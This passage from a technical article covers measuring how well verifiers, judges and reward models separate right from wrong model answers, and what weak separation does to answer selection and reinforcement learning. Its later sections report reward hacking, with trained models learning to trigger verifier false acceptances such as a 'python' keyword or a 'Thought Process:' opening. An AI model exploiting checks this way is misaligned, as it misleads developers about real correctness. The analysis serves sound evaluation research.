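Confidence scores have the same problem. A mean margin of 0.5 can come from 1,000 verdicts all at 0.5, or from 500 at 0 and 500 at 1. A histogram distinguishes the two cases, and so does a count of verdicts below a low margin such as 0.1. A box plot is less reliable. If half of the margins are 0.2 and half are 0.8, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.8 with the median at 0.5. The plot looks identical if 26% are at 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 26% at 0.8.

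### Question format and difficulty

A-VERT's margins separated correct verdicts from mistakes less clearly on multiple-choice exams than on bAbI's open questions. Using one margin cutoff for the whole dataset could therefore discard mostly exam questions and change what the benchmark measures.

Aguirre and colleagues also compared A-VERT's scores with human labels on each of the dataset's 91 subtasks and found a close fit (R² = 0.967). A-VERT's scores are therefore a good guide to where a model does well or badly. The fit is weaker evidence that single verdicts are correct, because five false acceptances and five false rejections in one subtask leave its score unchanged.

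Difficulty matters too. Kiyani and colleagues broke down the scores that DeepSeek-Chat gave to solutions of competition mathematics problems at three of the dataset's difficulty levels:

| Level | Solutions that are right | AUROC | Mean score, right | Mean score, wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (easy) | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 (medium) | 82.7% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
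| 5 (hard) | 47.9% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The gap narrowed because right solutions scored much lower on hard problems. Wrong solutions also scored slightly lower, so DeepSeek-Chat did not become more likely to accept them. With a fixed cutoff, these lower scores would probably cause more false rejections. The scores also moved away from 0 and 1. Half of them were within 0.004 of 0 or 1 at level 2, compared with within 0.158 at level 5.

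An error guarantee can also be an average. Kiyani and colleagues note that their method for deciding when to run a stronger check controls error rates only on average over all responses. An overall false acceptance rate of 5% could be 2% on four fifths of the wrong responses and 17% on the rest.

*Variation in Verification* shows more directly which type of error changes with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models both to solve problems and to verify one another's solutions without a reference answer. They divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the models solved them. TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while the true negative rate (1 − FPR) showed no clear trend. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of correct responses rejected in this study was 49.0% in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

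The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct response because their own answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier had made such an error in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. On hard language-reasoning problems, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5. This could happen if verifiers make the same common mistake as the models they judge, accepting the wrong answer and rejecting the right one.

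False acceptances depended more on which model wrote the response. When Qwen2.5-72B verified mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J on Qwen3-32B's solutions could therefore be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every right one. Wrong solutions from stronger models were more coherent and had fewer obvious slips, such as self-contradictions.

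These two breakdowns may interact, because weak models write most of the wrong responses to easy problems and their mistakes are easier to spot. That should raise the true negative rate on easy problems. Difficulty itself could raise the rate on harder problems, and the two effects could cancel out, which would explain the lack of a trend. Comparing difficulty levels separately for each model would keep the two effects apart.

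### Reward models and style

A subset can also isolate a suspected bias. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer a right response to a wrong one when the two differ in style. Each response has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, each with a chance value of 50%.

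For one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the accuracies on chat prompts were:

| Right response | Wrong response concise | Wrong response detailed | Wrong response detailed with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The model nearly always preferred a detailed response to a concise one, whether the detailed one was right or wrong. The average of the nine cells is 61.3%, so a reader who saw only the average might take the model for a mediocre judge of content.

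RM-Bench calls the three cells below the diagonal easy, those on the diagonal normal and the three above it hard. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that judges content does well on all three levels, while one that relies on length or formatting does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. A model that looked only at style would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs, for an average of 50%.

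Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average in 2024, 70.1%, but its accuracy on the hard pairs was 46.6%, below chance. A few models with lower overall averages did better than chance on the hard pairs. The 46.6% is itself an average over four equally weighted domains. The model scored 28.4% on hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it must have averaged about 64% in chat and safety.

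Newer reward models do much better on the same hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for a series of models from the same developer, alongside older ones such as INF-ORM:

| Reward model | Results published | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
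| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2025 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| 40M version of the previous model, trained on more data | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

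BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average but opposite strengths and weaknesses. SOLAR did better when the right response was the plainer one. Among the 2025 results, INF-ORM and the 8B Qwen3 model do equally well on easy pairs but differ by 16 points on hard ones.

A high score on the hard pairs rules out only the biases the subset was built to test, which are length and Markdown. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines several other persistent biases in five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

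### Different kinds of wrong answer

An evaluator can sort the wrong responses by type of error and compute a separate AUROC for each type against all the right responses. The overall AUROC is the average of these values, weighted by the number of wrong responses of each type.

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, broke down an average this way for scores that estimate confidence from a model's text alone. They gave questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks, without the options, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sampled five solutions per question and took the most common answer. They then divided the cases where that answer was wrong by whether any other sample had reached the right one.

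The table gives the range over the six combinations of model and benchmark. Each value is the probability that a wrong answer to a question with no correct samples gets lower confidence than the answer it is compared with.

| Confidence score | Compared with right answers | Compared with wrong answers where some sample was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.48–0.61 | 0.06–0.20 |
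| How much closer the reasoning is to one option than to the next, by embedding | 0.61–0.88 | 0.11–0.39 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.60–0.77 | 0.45–0.62 |

The last column compares two kinds of wrong answer, so the ideal value is about 0.5. The first two scores have far lower values, and another embedding-based score reached at most 0.44. These scores assigned higher confidence to wrong answers when the model had never found the right one.

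For the share of samples that agree, the reversal is partly a matter of definition. All five samples can agree on a wrong answer if none is right, but at most four can if one is right. The more serious result is in the middle column, where this score is close to chance. When a model makes the same mistake every time, agreement is about as high as when the model is right.

One confidence score, the lead of the most common sampled answer over the runner-up, had an overall AUROC of 0.68 to 0.78 for telling right answers from wrong ones. These overall figures barely show that the score detects indecision much better than consistent error. On the medical benchmark MedQA, the mean lead was 0.97 for right answers, 0.33 for wrong answers where some sample was right, and 0.79 for wrong answers where no sample was right.

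### Finding the cause of a checker's errors

For rule checkers, a breakdown by type of error can point to a specific fix. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, using 43 ways of rewriting a reference answer, most of which preserved its meaning and some of which changed it. Xin counted a rejection as a failure only if the checker claims to support that form of answer.

Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 79.9% of the equivalent rewrites. Changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of its failures. If removing stray spaces, line breaks and final periods fixed all those failures, acceptance would rise to about 98.6%.

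The share of failures is different from the failure rate, however:

| Type of rewrite | Rewrites tested | Rejected | Rejection rate | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitespace and punctuation | 15,704 | 5,846 | 37.2% | 93.0% |
| Sets | 634 | 238 | 37.5% | 3.8% |

The checker was equally likely to reject rewritten sets and answers with altered whitespace or punctuation. Whitespace and punctuation changes account for more of the failures because they made up half of the test. On an exam where many answers are sets, set notation could be the bigger problem. Xin cautions that real models do not produce all these variants equally often, so each type's share of the failures cannot be carried over to a benchmark.

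Another checker compares numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. Xin tested it on 1,287 wrong answers that were off by one, and it accepted 16.0% of them. It rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%. The fault would never appear on a test whose answers are all below 1,000, but on a test with large answers the checker would accept every answer that was off by one. It made no mistakes on the equivalent rewrites it managed to judge, so testing only right answers would have missed the fault.

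The distinction between shares and rates also applies to language-model judges. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors by its three best judges were wrong answers accepted as right. If 60% of the answers are wrong, a judge that misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will also make 60% of its errors by accepting wrong answers, so the share alone does not show that the judges are lenient.

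A judge can also make different errors on two subsets despite having similar J values. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge that looked for violations by AI agents with memory had a J of about 0.86 for confidentiality breaches and 0.83 for authorization breaches. For confidentiality, it missed only one of 62 violations but raised 95 false alarms, so most of its flags were wrong. For authorization, it missed nine of 64 and raised 26 false alarms.

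Two judges with similar averages may make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some errors came from accepting partial evidence, and others from adding requirements that the rubric didn't include.

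### Reporting results by subset

A report should give the worst subset's score next to the mean, with TPR and FPR as well as J, so that readers can see which type of error lowers the score. It should also state how the mean weights the subsets. RM-Bench gives its four domains equal weight, although mathematics has 529 samples and chat only 129. Weighting by samples would raise Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's 2024 average from 70.1% to about 72.1%.

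Each subset needs separate counts of right and wrong responses. Each A-VERT subtask has 180 responses, but about 82% of responses are right, so a typical subtask has only about 32 wrong ones. Two false acceptances among 32 give an FPR of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 20%. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in financial statements, reports the number of test items for each type and size of error. The models wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the error-free statements. The published rates for four of the models are all multiples of 1/43, so there were probably only 43 error-free statements. If so, a rate of 20.9% (nine of 43) has a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%.

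Xin uses the Wilson interval, which still works when a subset has no errors. For zero failures in 573 rewrites, it runs from 0% to 0.7%, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width. Xin's intervals may still be too narrow because many rewrites share a reference answer. Resampling reference answers, each with all its rewrites, would account for this. If a checker returns no verdicts for a subset, the entry should be "not available", as in Xin's tables, instead of 0%.

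Testing many subsets also makes it likely that at least one will look bad by chance. Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.90 everywhere, and a researcher tests it on 20 subsets with 30 correct responses each. There is about a 78% chance that at least one subset will show a TPR of 0.80 or lower. With A-VERT's 91 subtasks, a test at the 5% level would flag four or five on average even if the verifier worked equally well on all of them.

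Researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking chance variation for a weak subset by choosing the subsets before seeing the results and dividing the significance level by the number of subsets. With 20 subsets, a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each. They can also repeatedly shuffle the subset labels among the correct responses and record the lowest TPR each time, which shows how bad the worst subset usually looks by chance. For FPR, they would shuffle the labels among the incorrect responses and record the highest rate. If a subset looks bad after an open-ended search, the best test is to label new responses from that subset and measure it again.

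## What weak separation does when a verifier selects answers or trains a model

Suppose a model answers a question twice and a verifier keeps the answer with the higher score. The two answers are independent, and each is right with probability p. Both are right with probability p², and then either choice is fine. Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier scores it higher with probability a, the within-question AUROC. The accuracy of the chosen answer is therefore

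p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive this formula for a single question. Subtracting p gives the gain over taking one answer, p(1 − p)(2a − 1), which is 0 when the verifier is at chance. For a question that the model gets right half the time:

| Within-question AUROC | Accuracy of the chosen answer | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.583 | 0.54 | 4 points |
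| 0.799 | 0.65 | 15 points |
| 1 | 0.75 | 25 points |

The two middle rows use the same-question and pooled AUROCs that Zhou and colleagues found for the logit gap. A developer who put the pooled AUROC into the formula would expect a gain of 15 points but get about 4.

Over many questions, the average gain is the mean of p(1 − p) times 2a − 1, where a is the AUROC weighted by pairs. Weighting questions equally would give the wrong gain, because questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong offer few chances to choose between a right and a wrong answer. If the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its accuracy is still 50%, but the mean of p(1 − p) is only 0.09. A verifier with an AUROC of 0.583 then adds 1.5 points, and a perfect one adds only 9.

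### Choosing from many answers

With more than two answers, AUROC no longer determines the result. Consider three verifiers, again on a question that the model gets right half the time:

- Verifier A gives 60% of right answers a top score that no wrong answer gets. It gives everything else the same lower score.
- Verifier B gives 60% of wrong answers a low score that no right answer gets. It gives everything else the same higher score.
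- Verifier C scores every right answer above 95% of the wrong ones, but the other 5% of wrong answers get the highest scores of all.

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80, and at the best cutoff both have a J of 0.60. C has 0.95 on both measures. This is how often the highest-scored answer is right, with ties broken at random:

| Answers to choose from | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
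| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% | 73% |
| 4 | 83% | 71% | 85% |
| 16 | Over 99% | 71% | 67% |
| 64 | Over 99% | 71% | 20% |

The more answers there are to choose from, the more the choice depends on the highest scores. A gives its highest scores only to right answers. B gives its highest scores to all the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the answer it selects is right at most 71% of the time. C scores a few rare wrong answers above everything else, and as the number of answers grows, one of these will eventually be among them.

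Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy when choosing the best of N answers depends only on p, N and the whole ROC curve. As N grows, the only part of the curve that matters is the start, where FPR is close to 0. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, accuracy approaches sp/(sp + 1 − p). For B, the slope is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which gives the 71% in the table. If the curve starts with a vertical rise, as A's does, accuracy approaches 100%. Dorner and colleagues also prove that adding answers cannot lower accuracy when the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. This guarantee does not apply to C, because its curve starts flat and then rises.

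A verifier's performance with a few answers is a poor predictor of its performance with many. Dorner and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the same early results are compatible with accuracy approaching either 0% or 100% as the number of answers grows. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered a grade-school mathematics question, and several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three answers but diverged with more. The theorems apply to one question at a time, but two verifiers also diverged in this way on the full test set.

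Instead of picking the answer with the highest score, one can set a cutoff and keep the first answer that scores above it. The accuracy of this method equals the verifier's precision on that question. For C, a cutoff just below the scores of the right answers would give 95%, however many answers the model could write. Dorner and colleagues find that when the ROC curve is concave, this method does at least as well as choosing the best of N for the same average number of answers. With B, for example, it reaches 71.4% after an average of 1.4 answers, while choosing the best of four reaches 70.9%.

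Precision depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, whereas J depends on their difference. A verifier with a TPR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0 therefore has the same J as one with a TPR of 1.0 and an FPR of 0.9. Suppose half the answers they check are correct. All the answers the first verifier accepts will be correct, compared with about 53% of those the second accepts, but the first will check about 20 answers, on average, before it accepts one.

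A strict verifier can also make results worse if there is no second attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of software issues with a single attempt at each. Submitting only the attempts that a language-model verifier accepted lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had nothing else to submit.

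Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, the majority accepted right answers 1.03 times as often as a single judge did, but wrong answers 1.05 times as often, so there was no benefit. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions in GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which added 1.2 to 4.8 points depending on how many answers there were to choose from.

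### Which models to pair

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates the improvement from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. In terms of the earlier measures, verifier gain equals p(1 − p)J divided by the share of answers that the verifier accepts. It is therefore 0 when the verifier performs at chance, and it can be small even for a good verifier if the solver is nearly always right.

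Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Gains from verification were largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Mathematics and logic tasks benefited most.

A verifier's accuracy would have predicted these gains poorly. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate as verifiers, but they did not gain more from checking their own work. They accepted more of the wrong answers that they or related models had written. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

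Verifier gain can overstate the benefit of resampling when it is calculated from the precision over a whole dataset. For the earlier verifier that accepted every answer to an easy question and none to a hard one, verifier gain would be 40 points (a precision of 0.9 minus an accuracy of 0.5), but resampling would not improve accuracy. Lu and colleagues ran the resampling for 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, and the measured improvements correlated strongly with verifier gain. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, but not to predict the size of an improvement.

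### Training on a verifier's verdicts

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model writes a group of answers to each prompt and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Small biases in the verdicts can add up over thousands of training steps.

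Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a simplified version in which an answer is either right or wrong. A right answer has an average reward equal to TPR and a wrong one has an average reward equal to FPR, so the difference between them is J, the same number that determines how much of a true gap between models survives in measured results. If q is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then q changes at the rate

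−η × (J/σ) × q²(1 − q)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common during training. When J is positive, their share falls to zero, though more slowly when J is low. When J is 0, their share drifts at random, and when J is negative, it rises until wrong answers have replaced the correct ones.

The result depends on several assumptions:

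- The verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, not on its wording or format.
- Each training step is small.
- The model sometimes produces a right answer, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.
- There is no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, which is common in practice, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J.

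Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at random to produce the error rates they wanted, and measured accuracy on separate problems after 1,410 steps:

| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
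| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to test whether a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. In the table, a verifier with a J of 0.3 produced less than half of the possible improvement, which may matter more to a developer with a fixed budget.

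The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 also differ, with the one that makes only false rejections doing better than the one that makes only false acceptances. The equation explains this better if applied to the start of training than to late training. For a prompt that the model gets right 13% of the time, roughly its initial accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the first verifier and 0.7 for the second, so the model should learn more than twice as fast with the first at the beginning. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their prediction for late in training, but that prediction favors the verifier that did worse.

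GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant J is the one within each prompt. The verifier in the easy-and-hard-question example has a pooled J of 0.8, but the model would learn nothing from it because it would give every answer in a group the same reward.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

The errors in that experiment were random by design, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) studied these repeated errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and registered the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) in some runs and a stronger suite (about 105 per task) in others. After 400 steps, the models trained on the stronger suite were ahead by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

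During training with the weak tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed at about 15% in one model family, was also flat in a second, and fell slightly in a third. Longer 800-step runs in two of the families showed no growth either, though in one of them a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

Zhang places the weak suite where J is positive, because on average the suite still passes right programs more often than wrong ones. Wrong programs did not become more common, which agrees with the theory, but the theory also predicts that they should disappear, and in two families they did not. A wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a right one, so the algorithm does not favor either.

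The errors behind the 15% average were concentrated in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and flagged tasks where some passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. On flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. In about one in eight groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the stronger tests, so training reinforced only programs that failed them. Zhang concludes that "averages are the wrong resolution" for checking a reward. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs from the first model that failed the stronger tests found that 48% were wrong. Many of the rest failed because the stronger tests were faulty.

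### Errors that cluster within a group

Averaging over a group of answers reduces noise only to the extent that the verifier's errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-1.5B. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). By the formula for correlated responses given earlier, eight answers then give as much information about the verifier's error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

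The correlation was close to 0 for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. If a checker cannot parse square roots and all eight answers contain one, it rejects the whole group and the model learns nothing from that prompt. However, differences in difficulty between prompts can also produce a correlation, even if errors are independent within each prompt, and Xin does not separate the two explanations. People labeled only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, so the estimate relies mostly on automatic labels. Switching between four rule checkers had little practical effect, since at most 0.83% of groups contained an answer that one checker would have reinforced and another discouraged.

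### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the model cannot exploit, such as those in Zhang's test suites, have limited effects or gradually lower accuracy. False acceptances that the model can learn to trigger are the most damaging.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. In another case, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like a chain of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

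A high J at the start of training does not prevent this. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, except that it accepts every wrong answer containing a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, J is 0.79. But those answers receive an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for right answers, so training favors them from the beginning. Once every wrong answer contains the phrase, FPR is 1 and J is −0.1. The theory of Rad and colleagues does not cover this case because the error rate depends on wording as well as correctness.

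Other results depart from the theory in both directions. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. The model learned from the correctly marked questions despite a J of −1 on the others, presumably because learning carries over between questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed only 30%, although the average J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards, which have a J of 0, compared with 29.1 points from true ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Possible causes include a side effect of the training algorithm and test questions in the model's earlier training data. Better scores after training are therefore not enough to show that a verifier is above chance, and random rewards make a useful baseline.

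### How far above chance to require

The right threshold depends on the use:

| Use | Measure to require | Chance | How far above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between two answers | Within-question AUROC, weighted by pairs | 0.5 | At least g/(2v), for a gain of g when the mean of p(1 − p) is v |
| Choosing the highest score among many | Accuracy of the chosen answer, with the planned number of answers | The model's accuracy on one answer | Enough to pay for the extra answers |
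| Resampling until the verifier accepts | TPR divided by FPR, within questions | 1 | The target odds of a right answer divided by the current odds |
| Training | J within prompts, on the model's own answers | 0 | Whole interval above 0 for every common type of answer, and preferably 0.7 or more overall |

A verifier that chooses between two answers needs an AUROC of at least 0.60 to raise accuracy by five percentage points if the model gets every question right half the time. If the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, the verifier needs an AUROC of at least 0.78. To raise accuracy from 50% to 90% by resampling until an answer is accepted, a verifier must accept right answers at nine times the rate of wrong ones. The verifier from the 200-response example, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, accepts right answers at only 4.5 times the rate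 of wrong ones and would raise accuracy to about 82%.

When there are many answers to choose from, a small labeled trial is safer than any summary measure. Iyengar used such trials, typically with 32 answers per task, to choose the models, the number of answers and the amount of checking. These choices came within 0.8 points of the best possible ones on new tasks, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Dorner and colleagues' results are a reason to include as many answers per question in the trial as the final system will use.

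The 0.7 figure for training is a rough guide, based on the experiment in which a verifier with a J of 0.7 produced almost three quarters of the improvement that a perfect one did. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of the answers were right, these accuracies would correspond to J values of 0.62 and 0.84, so a J well above 0 can still be too low. Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize precision over J. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J, which favors the verifier with the lower FPR.

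Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring J, with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend testing language-model verifiers with inputs designed to fool them, and tracking a more trusted reward alongside the one used for training. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted one stalls or falls, the model may have found an error to exploit.
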